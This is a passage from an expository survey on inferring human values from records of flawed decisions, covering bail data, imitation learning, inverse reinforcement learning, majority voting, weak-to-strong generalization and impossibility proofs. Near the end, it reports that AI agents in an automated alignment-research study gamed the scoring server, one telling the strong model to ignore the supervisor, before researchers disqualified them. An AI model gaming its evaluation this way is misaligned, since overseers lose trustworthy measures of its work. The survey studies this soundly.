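# Learning human values from records of flawed human decisions

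## What a record of decisions contains and what it leaves out

Machine learning and economics share the problem of learning values from behaviour. Researchers start from a record of people's decisions and try to work out what those people care about, well enough for a computer system to act on their behalf. The person whose decisions are recorded, called the demonstrator, may be a driver, a doctor, a shopper or someone paid to rate a chatbot's answers. Demonstrators make mistakes because they hurry, believe false things or fall into habits, and the record doesn't show which decisions they would take back. A system that learns from the record therefore learns from both their values and their mistakes.

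American bail courts keep unusually full records of this kind. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and in New York City that decision depends on a prediction of whether the defendant will return to court. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) covers 569,265 such decisions made by 265 judges between November 2008 and November 2013. Each entry gives the defendant's age, sex and race, the charges and their severity, earlier arrests and convictions, any earlier failure to appear, a code for the judge, and the judge's decision. If the judge released the defendant, the entry also shows whether the defendant returned to court and whether the police made a new arrest.

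*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count showing that over 60 per cent of the US population lives where courts use statistical risk tools. Those tools predict what a defendant will do. A system that recommended decisions would also need to weigh a missed hearing against a month in jail, which the tools don't do. Judges' past decisions are the obvious place to look for how to weigh them.

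### What may lie behind one entry

Suppose a record shows that a judge released a nineteen-year-old accused of shoplifting who had missed one court date. Her decision may reflect a value, such as the view that jail does special harm to the young and that this justifies accepting more risk. It may instead reflect a belief that teenagers with one missed date nearly always turn up the next time, which could be right or badly wrong. Or she may have had private information that the file lacks, such as having seen the defendant's mother in court, promising to bring him back.

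A puzzling pattern of releases might come from misjudged risk, the judge's own preferences, or something she learned in the courtroom. Rambachan and Ludwig treat this ambiguity as the central difficulty of their study. The explanations also overlap. They give the example of the defendant's family circumstances, which the data leave out. A judge who learns that a defendant is married might revise her estimate of the risk, be more reluctant to jail him, or both.

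The judge's state, such as fatigue, may also affect a decision. A famous study of Israeli parole hearings found that judges were 60 percentage points more likely to grant parole at the start of a session or just after a break than at the end of one. Other researchers have disputed that reading of the data, and a large study of American decisions found much smaller changes. *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2022) analysed 96,318 arraignments (first court appearances) before 41 judges in one large urban court system. After adjusting for the mix of cases, it found that release rates fell by about 6 percentage points between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m., and again between 6 p.m. and 9:15 p.m. But rates did not recover after meals and stayed flat in the sessions that followed, which is hard to explain by fatigue. Fatigue may have affected some of the recorded decisions,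 but nobody can tell which ones.

A judge's reaction to a defendant's face may matter more. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained an algorithm to predict jailing from the pixels of the mug shot alone, and it accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in who went to jail. Jailing rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the algorithm's top and bottom quarters of faces, compared with 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes. The researchers tentatively attribute the effect to judicial error. The New York file has no field for photographs, so an analyst using it would see any such effect only as unexplained variation, or would attribute it to whichever recorded fact correlated with it.

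Judges also differ from one another. A study of nearly 70,000 New York City arraignments, described in the publication Inquest, found that judges who had been prosecutors or police officers were about 4 percent more likely to order pretrial detention than a comparison group of judges without that background. The former prosecutors and officers may care more about public safety or may overestimate the danger, and the figure is consistent with both explanations.

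A recorded decision does not always reflect a judge's own choice. Liu and colleagues point out that past decisions in institutions like courts combine official policy, priority rules and personal discretion. Judges also sometimes misread the information in front of them. The way researchers code decisions can distort the record further. Shroff and Vamvourellis count any bail as the opposite of release, with good reason, since only just over 7 per cent of the defendants who needed bail money posted it at the hearing. But a judge who set a small sum may have wanted the defendant to go home with a reason to return, in which case the coding records the opposite of what she meant.

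### Copying decisions and inferring goals

There are two main ways to learn from such a record. The simpler one, imitation learning, fits a policy, which is a rule that gives the action a person takes in each situation, or the chance of each possible action. For example, a system can learn from thousands of one judge's cases to predict what she would do with the next. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, note that this works well when data are plentiful and new cases resemble the old ones. Because the system only learns to predict the judge's decisions, it doesn't need to assume they were good, but it also has no way to aim at better ones.

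Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer what the demonstrator values from the recorded decisions. It looks for a reward function, a numerical score for situations and actions, under which the recorded behaviour makes sense as an attempt to score highly. It is called inverse because in ordinary reinforcement learning a programmer supplies the reward function and the system finds a policy by trial and error.

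In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics, Rawat and Rust (2026) use chess as an example of a task whose reward everyone knows: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. A program can use that reward to learn by playing itself repeatedly and become stronger than any human. A program that only imitated grandmasters would aim to play like them, including their blunders. Nobody can write down the reward for bail decisions or driving, so a system meant to outperform its demonstrators has to infer the reward from them somehow.

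In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give reasons for preferring an inferred reward to a copied policy, including that it can be used to outperform people and can carry over to new surroundings. In an example from Rawat and Rust, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting reward function can score a new road that appears in none of the trips, using features such as its length and gradient. Similarly, economists studied Denmark, which has one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has seldom changed the rate. They inferred what car buyers want under the existing tax and computed what buyers would do under taxes that had never been tried.

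Developers of language models get a reward function from people's ratings of answers rather than through IRL. Those ratings also mix people's values with their mistakes.

Between what someone wants and what she does there is a further step, and the mistakes happen in it. Armstrong and Mindermann call it the planner: the process, with all its errors, that turns a reward function into a policy. Writing R for the reward function, p for the planner and π for the policy,

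p(R) = π

A record of decisions is evidence only about a person's policy π, which is what they choose in each situation. To infer their reward function R, which represents their values, a researcher has to assume something about their planner p, which is how they turn values into choices. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that the person always picks the best option, or usually picks it but makes some random errors.

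Banerjee and colleagues give a simple example of flawed planning. In their toy driving world, a car earns 100 points for reaching its goal, loses 100 for hitting a parked car, and slips sideways on ice with probability 0.4. A driver who notices everything steers around the ice, while one with a strong tendency to overlook ice drives straight across it and risks hitting the parked cars, even though both have the same reward function.

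Overlooking ice is a systematic error because it recurs in the same direction, so recording more trips would only show it more times. Noise is error that varies at random from one decision or person to the next, such as a hand slipping on the wheel, sometimes left and sometimes right. It tends to cancel out over many decisions. Both terms describe the pattern of the errors, but an observer can't identify an error without some idea of what the driver wanted. For example, a judge who is always more lenient with young people shows a pattern as regular as the driver's, but she may intend it.

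How researchers interpret noise depends partly on their field. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually attribute apparent randomness to things the person knew but the data omit, such as the mother in the courtroom. IRL researchers tend to treat it as randomness in the choice itself. Both approaches lead to nearly the same formulas.

### From choices to numbers

The idea that choices show what people want predates machine learning. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed it in 1938, and it is called revealed preference. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she is taken to prefer the one she bought. The idea was attractive because purchases are easy to observe, while satisfaction can't be measured directly. But it is a strong assumption about values, because it requires the shopper to choose consistently and never buy the wrong thing.

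Real people do not. Offer someone crisps or salad every day for a month and she may well take crisps on some days and salad on others. Much of the work on IRL therefore uses a softer rule, Boltzmann rationality, in which better options are more likely but never certain. The probability of action a in situation s is

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

where Q(s, a) is the value of the action, including whatever it leads to later, and the sum runs over every available action a′. The number β, the inverse temperature, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses blindly, and as β grows she comes ever closer to always choosing the best. Researchers still build on this model. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, use it for a person who is still finding out what she likes. *Robots That Know What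 to Ask* (2026) applies it to people who show a robot how to do a task, with a separate β for each feature of the task, since someone may attend closely to one thing and carelessly to another.

Suppose now that the person takes crisps 70 per cent of the time and salad 30 per cent, and that nothing later depends on the choice, so that the value of each option is just its reward R. Dividing one probability by the other makes the sum cancel:

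0.7 / 0.3 = exp(β (R_crisps − R_salad))

Taking logarithms gives

R_crisps − R_salad = ln(0.7 / 0.3) / β ≈ 0.85 / β

With β = 1, the inferred value gap is about 0.85. This figure has no unit, and only the gap matters, so adding ten to both scores would change nothing. The gap can also be used to predict choices that aren't in the record. If the same person also takes salad over rice cakes 70 per cent of the time, the two gaps add up to about 1.69, and the formula predicts that she would take crisps over rice cakes about 84 per cent of the time, even though she has never been offered that pair.

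Setting β to 1 was an assumption. The 70 per cent fits equally well with β = 2 and a gap of 0.42, or with β = 0.5 and a gap of 1.69. A wrong β is fairly harmless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that it only rescales the inferred reward, whereas other mismatches between the model and the person can leave a bias that no number of demonstrations removes. Another assumption is that she picks crisps more often because she values them more, but habit could produce the same 70 per cent.

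### What stands in for the truth

A record of decisions doesn't show what would have happened if the demonstrator had chosen another option. When a judge jails a defendant, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have come back to court. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) points out that bail data therefore contain outcomes only for the defendants whom judges released. Researchers call this gap selective labels.

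Even a full set of outcomes would not settle what a system ought to learn. For that, researchers would need a ground-truth value signal, a trustworthy measure of how good a decision was by the person's own values. In chess, the result of the game provides this. A bail file records whether the defendant came back, but not whether releasing him was a good decision by the judge's values. She may think a one-in-five risk of his not appearing is well worth taking, and if he then stays away, that is bad luck rather than a mistake on her part. The file doesn't record how she weighs a missed hearing against weeks in jail, and she may never have put a figure on it. Researchers could ask her, but haste and false beliefs can affect her answer just as they affect her decisions.

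Each kind of evidence on the subject therefore uses a substitute for the signal. In proofs, researchers stipulate it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, for instance, define a true reward function, hide it from an imaginary observer who sees only behaviour, and work out what the observer can and cannot recover. Their theorems apply to people only as far as people resemble the model. In computer tests, researchers specify the goal and the errors, as Banerjee and colleagues did with 1,000 simulated drivers, and can check an inference against what they specified.

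Experiments with people have no such answer key. Researchers can instead use a second choice, made with more time or information, or ask the person which of her choices were mistakes. Either way, they have to assume that her later judgment is better. Court and hospital records contain outcomes for some cases and decisions by many people in similar cases. To use these records, Rambachan and Ludwig also make an assumption about which facts a judge may care about and which should only inform her predictions. Researchers can check ratings of language models' answers against another rating from an expert, a larger panel or the same person on another day.

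## Copying decisions: which errors are averaged away and which are kept

Imitation learning doesn't require a theory of what a demonstrator values, so it is the simplest setting for studying what happens to the mistakes in a record. The arithmetic below rests on the assumption that every case has a right decision, which an observer knows and the system doesn't.

### Why a faithful copy keeps the error rate

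Say a judge meets a hundred defendants whose files look alike. She releases 70 and jails 30, and release was right for all of them. A system learning from her record has to settle on q, the probability that she releases a defendant of this kind. Training adjusts q to raise a score, usually the average logarithm of the probability that the system gave to what the judge actually did:

score = 0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q)

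The score peaks where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which is at q = 0.7. A system that gave the right answer a higher probability would score worse, with q = 0.9 giving about −0.76 against −0.61 for q = 0.7. Training therefore pushes the system towards the judge's error rate, and a longer record only makes it match that rate more closely. If the system then chooses at random with those probabilities, it wrongly jails about 30 defendants in every hundred, as she did.

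Pooling several demonstrators changes little. If three judges are right 60, 70 and 80 per cent of the time on such cases and each handles a third of them, a system that copies their decisions is right 70 per cent of the time. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a perfect copy of a group's decisions never outperforms the group's best member, provided that every member is equally likely to have supplied the decision in any given case. The copy's expected result is then an average of the members' results, so it cannot exceed the best of them.

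If the system instead always outputs the most likely decision, then with q = 0.7 it releases all hundred defendants, and the judge's 30 errors disappear. The training is the same, and only the last step, which turns probabilities into a decision, has changed. In language models, a setting called the temperature (τ) controls this step. The program usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The system releases 70 per cent of these defendants at τ = 1, 84 per cent at τ = 0.5, 97 per cent at τ = 0.25, and almost all of them when τ is near zero.

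Suppose a judge choosing between two options is right only 30 per cent of the time in one kind of case, perhaps because she misreads some fact in the file. A copy at τ = 1 is also right 30 per cent of the time, but a copy that always outputs her most likely decision is never right. Lowering the temperature removes noise, but it can also turn a mistake the judge often makes into one the copy always makes. It improves accuracy only where the judge is right more than half the time. Kleinberg and colleagues tried a model that predicts judges' decisions on real bail cases, which are discussed later with the court records.

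### Drift and misleading cues

A judge's mistake in one case usually doesn't affect the next, but a driver or robot makes decisions in sequence. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains, a copy learns from situations the expert got into. A small error can carry it into a situation the expert never met, where it is more likely to err again. Suppose a copy has a one in a thousand chance of slipping at each step and never recovers from its first slip. Over 100 steps, it spends an average of about 5 off course, compared with 0.1 if each slip lasted only one step. Over 200 steps, the average rises to about 19.

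*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that in discrete settings, the error from ordinary copying grows at worst with the square of the sequence length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the error. It also cites a 2024 result in which a different training score removes the dependence on length. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the error can grow exponentially with length even when the system being steered is stable. The standard remedy, DAgger, is to let the copy act, ask the expert what she would have done in the situations it reached, add her answers to the record and train again. DAgger reduces the drift but leaves the expert's systematic errors in place, because it treats her answers as correct.

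A system that copies decisions can also learn to rely on something that merely accompanies them. In a classic example, retold in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025), a system learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. The brake indicator is lit while the driver brakes, so the system learns to brake when the indicator is already on. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a coffee-making robot that locates the cup by looking for the bowl that always stood beside it in training. The record doesn't reveal the fault, because the cue and the decision occur together there. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, found that giving a system more information can make it perform worse for this reason. Their remedy again goes beyond the record, by letting the system act or by querying the expert.

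### A majority with a shared blind spot

With several demonstrators, taking the most likely decision amounts to taking a vote. Whether the vote helps depends on how their errors line up.

Imagine eleven people who judge every case separately. On 80 per cent of cases each of them is right 70 per cent of the time. The other 20 per cent are misleading in some way that catches everyone, and there each person is right only 30 per cent of the time. Within each kind of case the errors are independent. The majority is right when at least six of the eleven are, so on ordinary cases its accuracy is

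Σ C(11, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11−k), for k from 6 to 11, which is about 0.92

where C(11, k) counts the ways of choosing k people out of eleven. On misleading cases the same sum, with 0.3 and 0.7 exchanged, gives 0.08.

| Kind of case | Share of cases | One person right | Majority of 11 right | Majority of a huge group right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 70% | 92% | 100% |
| Misleading | 20% | 30% | 8% | 0% |
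| All | 100% | 62% | 75% | 80% |

The majority vote raises overall accuracy from 62 to 75 per cent, but it also raises the error rate on misleading cases from 70 to 92 per cent. Misleading cases account for 37 per cent of an individual's errors and 75 per cent of the majority's. If those cases involve one sort of defendant, for example, the vote leaves those defendants worse off even though overall accuracy is higher.

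Adding more people doesn't improve on the results in the last column. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a group grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of situations in which its members do worse than chance, which here is 20 per cent. By the paper's measure, which is based on how tightly a group's vote share clusters, n people are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters, where γ is the correlation between members' errors. In the example γ is about 0.11, so the eleven people are equivalent to about five independent voters, and no number of such people is equivalent to more than about nine.

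A majority vote can even be wrong more often than its average member. If three people are each wrong 40 per cent of the time, and exactly two of them are wrong on 60 per cent of cases, the majority is wrong 60 per cent of the time. According to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), the majority's error rate is at most twice the average member's.

A majority vote can keep errors that language models share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that the majority answer was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. More accurate models may not fix this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language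 Models* (2025) found that they share more of their errors.

### Estimating error rates from disagreements

The Colombian researchers had an answer key. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that needs no answer key and estimates each judge's error rate from the judges' answers alone. It estimates a table for each judge, called a confusion matrix, of the chance of each answer for each possible truth. A doctor's table might show that she calls 90 per cent of sick patients sick and 20 per cent of healthy ones sick. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains that the key assumption is that once the truth is fixed, one judge's answer carries no information about another's.

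*DAiSEE* (2016), a project in which people labelled video clips for boredom, engagement and similar states, describes the estimation as a loop. The program first estimates the right label for each clip from everyone's answers. It then counts how often each person's answers differ from those estimates, and uses these error rates to estimate the labels again, giving more weight to the more reliable people. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

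It may seem odd that disagreements can reveal accuracy at all. Take two possible answers and judges who are equally accurate whichever answer is true. Two judges with accuracies p₁ and p₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is a = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). This rearranges to

2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

With three judges, there are three such equations and three unknown accuracies. If Ann and Bob agree on 74 per cent of cases, Ann and Cara on 66 per cent, and Bob and Cara on 62 per cent, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two figures that involve Ann, 0.48 and 0.32, and dividing by 0.24 gives (2p − 1)² = 0.64, so Ann is right 90 per cent of the time. The same steps give 80 per cent for Bob and 70 per cent for Cara.

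But 0.64 has two square roots. The negative one makes Ann right 10 per cent of the time, Bob 20 and Cara 30, and it fits the disagreements equally well. The ambiguity is easiest to see with three equally accurate judges who agree pairwise 68 per cent of the time. Their accuracy p has to satisfy

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68

which has the solutions p = 0.8 and p = 0.2. Either they are usually right or they are usually wrong, and more cases won't tell which. An analyst picks 0.8 by assuming that judges do better than chance. The proofs in the next section run into the same trouble with a reward function and its exact negative.

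For courtroom facts, the assumption that judges beat chance is mild, but the independence assumption is much stronger. Any two of the eleven people agree on 58 per cent of ordinary cases (0.7² + 0.3²) and also on 58 per cent of misleading ones. Putting 0.58 into the equation above gives an accuracy of 70 per cent, but they are actually right 62 per cent of the time. Assuming that they beat chance doesn't correct this estimate, because they do beat chance overall. Their votes have exactly the same pattern as those of eleven independent people who each have a 70 per cent chance of being right on every case. An analyst would therefore expect the majority to be right 92 per cent of the time, when it is actually right 75 per cent of the time.

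*Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes that the 1979 algorithm came with no guarantee that the answers determine the error rates, and that later work supplied one for special cases. It says it is unclear whether the answers also determine the error rates in extended models that allow some items to be harder than others, which is roughly the kind of model needed for the eleven people.

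### A chess program stronger than its teachers

Chess is a cleaner test, because winning shows who played better. Zhang and colleagues took about a billion games played by people on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained fairly small language models (50 million parameters) to predict the next character in the transcript of a game. They trained each model only on games by players rated below a modest cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The transcripts contained the moves and final results, but not the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings.

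Each model then played 100 games against the chess engine Stockfish at each of three levels. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at a strength of about 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. At a temperature of 1, they were no stronger than those players, as the proof about perfect copies predicts.

Most of the gain came from a few positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to compare the 1000-cap model's moves at low temperature with its moves at a temperature of 1. The low temperature raised the model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's top-ranked move 30 per cent of the time instead of 23. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play sensibly but blunder in different places, so averaging removes their blunders.

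The model with the 1500 cap did not surpass the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random slips, but that 1500 players don't differ from 2000 players in the same way. The difference between 1500 and 2000 would then be knowledge that few people in the record have. Their evidence is that players' moves in common positions vary less as the cap rises. This evidence is weak because it rests on three datasets, and because a wide spread of moves may mean that several are equally good, not that people err independently. They also say that a model's ability to remove errors is not evidence that it can find solutions beyond a human expert.

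### Sources that know different things

A year later, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, distinguished three ways a copy might outperform its sources: denoising, selection and generalization. To test them, the researchers invented a network of facts about fictional people and places and gave simulated experts partly false versions of it. They then trained a language model on paragraphs the experts wrote. Because the researchers had invented the facts, they could check every answer.

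Denoising is the averaging seen in chess, and it requires the experts' errors to be uncorrelated. With 100 experts who each had only 20 per cent of the facts right, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at temperature zero, but stayed close to 20 per cent at a temperature of 1. A vote among such inaccurate experts could succeed because the questions had many possible wrong answers and the researchers scattered the errors among them at random. The right answer only needed to be more common than any single wrong one. If the experts had all believed the same falsehood, the model would have learned it. Abreu and colleagues say that non-experts often share misconceptions, so their errors are rarely uncorrelated.

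Selection can work despite shared misconceptions if people speak more often about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90 per cent of the time in their own field and 50 per cent in the other's, and questions come equally from both fields. Each averages 70 per cent. If each writes nine tenths of the available text on their own field, a plain copy of that text is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86 per cent of the time, with no change of temperature. The proof that a copy never beats its best source doesn't apply here, because it assumes that everyone contributes equally to every kind of case. In the experiments, given enough experts who mostly kept to their subject, a model came close to perfect accuracy even though each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts. Court records meet this condition only if the judges who understand a kind of case best also decide more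 of those cases.

Generalization means combining facts that no single expert holds together. For example, one expert knows where a person was born, another knows that town's mayor, and the model has to name the mayor of the person's birthplace. This was the hardest route. The model answered 34 per cent of such questions correctly, against 20 per cent for simple guessing strategies, and over 60 per cent when it wrote out the intermediate step. The experts in this test were given no false facts, so the result shows that a model can combine correct facts, but not what happens when the facts are wrong.

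### Weak supervisors and strong students

The student in these experiments starts with little or no knowledge of the subject. A modern language model has read a great deal before anyone trains it on a particular person's decisions, and it may already know better than the person. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, set out to measure how much that helps. They used a small model as a stand-in for a fallible human supervisor. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison they also trained the large model on correct answers. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

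PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 75, and the large model trained on correct answers 90, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0.

The students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was a model at about the level of GPT-2. Chess puzzles gave mixed results, with scores near zero for the weakest supervisors. Results were worst on the task closest to learning values, predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, where the students usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap. The "correct answers" for this task were people's comparisons, so even a student with a perfect score would only have matched the raters, including any mistakes they shared.

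Burns and colleagues found clear signs that students copied their supervisors' errors. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which can't happen unless they repeat some mistakes. When the gap between the two models was large, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student fitted its supervisor's errors. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have added about 15 percentage points to the performance gap recovered on the language tasks, but finding that peak requires the correct answers. A partial remedy was to add a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. The term assumes that the student's confident disagreements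 are mostly correct, and it didn't help in every case.

An appendix to the study tests random and systematic errors separately. The researchers first built supervisors whose answers the student could reproduce exactly, because they used a subset of the student's own information. Students trained on these supervisors' labels were barely more accurate than the labels. The researchers then randomly flipped correct labels until they had the same error rate. Students trained on these were far more accurate than their labels, so two records with the same error rate can differ greatly in how useful they are to a learner. When the researchers added random flips to the reproducible supervisor's answers, the student removed the flips and came close to that supervisor's original accuracy.

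In an extreme version, Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's answer into every question, which made it trivial to copy. Recovery fell to 0.002, or 0.046 with the confidence term. They worry about copying because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say. In their main results, however, larger students surprisingly repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did. But those errors came from small models, and human errors may be easier for a large model to learn.

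Later theory has mostly confirmed the limits. In the setting of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), training on weak labels doesn't converge on the right answer, because the labels are biased and adding more labels doesn't remove the bias. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) attributes the limits mainly to the quality of the supervisor and the training objective, and advises against training for too long.

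Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that, across 12 pairs of student and supervisor models and 15 datasets, students gained more on tasks where their predictions were less similar to their supervisors', after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also found that different models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, which would shrink this benefit.

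Some researchers use no supervisor at all. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that a model can easily predict from one another, then trains on them. Training on these labels matched training on correct labels in one test of truthfulness and one of school mathematics, and it beat training on crowdsourced human labels for general chatbot answers. The method assumes that the most coherent set of labels is the true one, so it would also accept a misconception that is shared and consistent.

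Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, filter the supervisor's labels with a small network trained to estimate, from the supervisor's internal activity, whether each answer is right. In one comparison on general-knowledge questions, the supervisor was right 43 per cent of the time and the student, before training, 74 per cent. Training on a random selection of labels brought the student to 75 per cent, training on labels where two supervisors agreed to 77, and training on the filtered labels to 81, level with training on correct answers. The filter did better than agreement because the researchers had trained it with correct answers to similar questions from another test. It worked less well when they applied it to a different kind of task, such as chess after training on multiple-choice questions. For human values, there is no obvious similar task with reliable answers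 on which to train such a filter.

The highest recovery figures come from 2026. On a dataset of chat preferences, two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues then gave the problem to nine copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, which reached 0.97 after five days at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method also recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding.

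One of the methods, which scored 0.78, derives from Dawid and Skene's. It estimates how the supervisor's error rate varies from example to example, corrects the labels accordingly, retrains the student and repeats the process. It also needs a second opinion on the labels, which it takes from the strong model's own prior judgments. When Wen and colleagues tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production systems, the gain was half a point, within the range of chance. Their explanation was that the model's prior preferences between answers were too weak to correct much.

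The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a score computed from those labels. Anthropic says it chose the problem because it has a single objective measure. Some agents still looked for ways around it. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and told the strong model to choose that answer and ignore the supervisor. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries. No server could return a score for a judge's values, so nobody could tell which of the nine agents' ideas had worked.

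*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) examines how much outside information a learner needs. It proves that a student that learns by linear methods inherits only the errors it can represent. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. Disagreements among supervisors show how their errors differ, but not the error they share. Li and Cai construct two worlds with identical unlabelled data, where the student should favour the first supervisor in one world and the second in the other.

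A fairly small number of clean labels can be enough to choose among the supervisors. The number needed depends on how many supervisors there are and how their errors are arranged, not on the size of the student's representation. The clean labels may be noisy, as long as the noise averages out to zero. For bail, this would require a modest set of decisions that could be noisy but had none of the systematic errors in the rest of the record, and someone would have to know which decisions those were.

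## Proofs that behaviour alone cannot reveal values

A longer record removes noise, and a few clean labels can help a learner choose among flawed supervisors. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that, without further assumptions, an observer could learn nothing about a person's values from even an unlimited record with no such labels. They proved part of this claim and argued for the rest, and the dispute is mostly about the unproved part.

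### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows where each action leads and with what probability. The observer also knows the person's whole policy π, including what she would do in situations that have never come up, so watching her for longer would add nothing. The remaining task is to split π into a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π. They call any pair that satisfies this equation compatible with the policy.

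Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. A judge with this planner would make the same decisions whether she wanted to protect the public, empty the jails or fill them, so her decisions are no evidence of which she wants.

The second half of the theorem is that, for any planner that can produce the policy, some reward function makes it do so. An analyst who assumes that a judge never errs can therefore always find values by which all the judge's decisions were right. Economists have a similar result about judges' mistakes, which comes up later with the court records.

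Assigning probabilities to the pairs doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an analyst initially thinks one compatible pair is three times as likely as another. Both pairs predict exactly the same behaviour, so the odds are still three to one after she reads the record. Her conclusion about the person's values depends on what she believed about planners at the start. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive how things ought to be from how they are without an extra assumption.

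### Rival readings of the crisps

The person in the earlier snack example takes crisps rather than salad 70 per cent of the time. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula gives crisps a lead of about 0.85 in her reward function. Suppose now that her planner can also contain a pull towards crisps, t, which affects what she picks but is no part of what she values. Her choices then satisfy

β (R_crisps − R_salad) + t = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

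and many combinations fit.

| Reading | R_crisps − R_salad | β | t | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes crisps better | 0.85 | 1 | 0 | Crisps |
| She likes salad better, but crisps tempt her | −0.5 | 1 | 1.35 | Salad |
| She likes both equally and takes crisps from habit | 0 | 1 | 0.85 | Either |
| She tends to choose what she likes less | −0.85 | −1 | 0 | Salad |

All four readings predict that she will choose crisps 70 per cent of the time, but a service that ordered her food would send different items depending on which reading it adopted.

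Offering her more snacks doesn't show which reading is right. She also takes salad over rice cakes 70 per cent of the time, so the plain reading predicts that she will take crisps over rice cakes about 84 per cent of the time. On the temptation reading, she values crisps only 0.35 more than rice cakes, but temptation adds 1.35, and the total of about 1.7 also gives 84 per cent. The reading on which she picks what she likes less gives the same figure.

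Suppose she picks salad whenever she has to order a day ahead. This doesn't prove that she really wants salad, because her policy already includes her advance orders, and a suitable planner can explain those too. She may like crisps better and order salad because she forgets how hungry she will be, or because she wants to look disciplined. Most people would find one of these stories more believable than the other, but they would be drawing on something other than her choices.

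### Why a perfect demonstrator is easier to read

IRL researchers already knew that a flawless demonstrator's behaviour fits many reward functions. That ambiguity is much milder than the one that arises with a flawed demonstrator. Part of it is the harmless freedom to shift or rescale all the scores, as in the crisps example.

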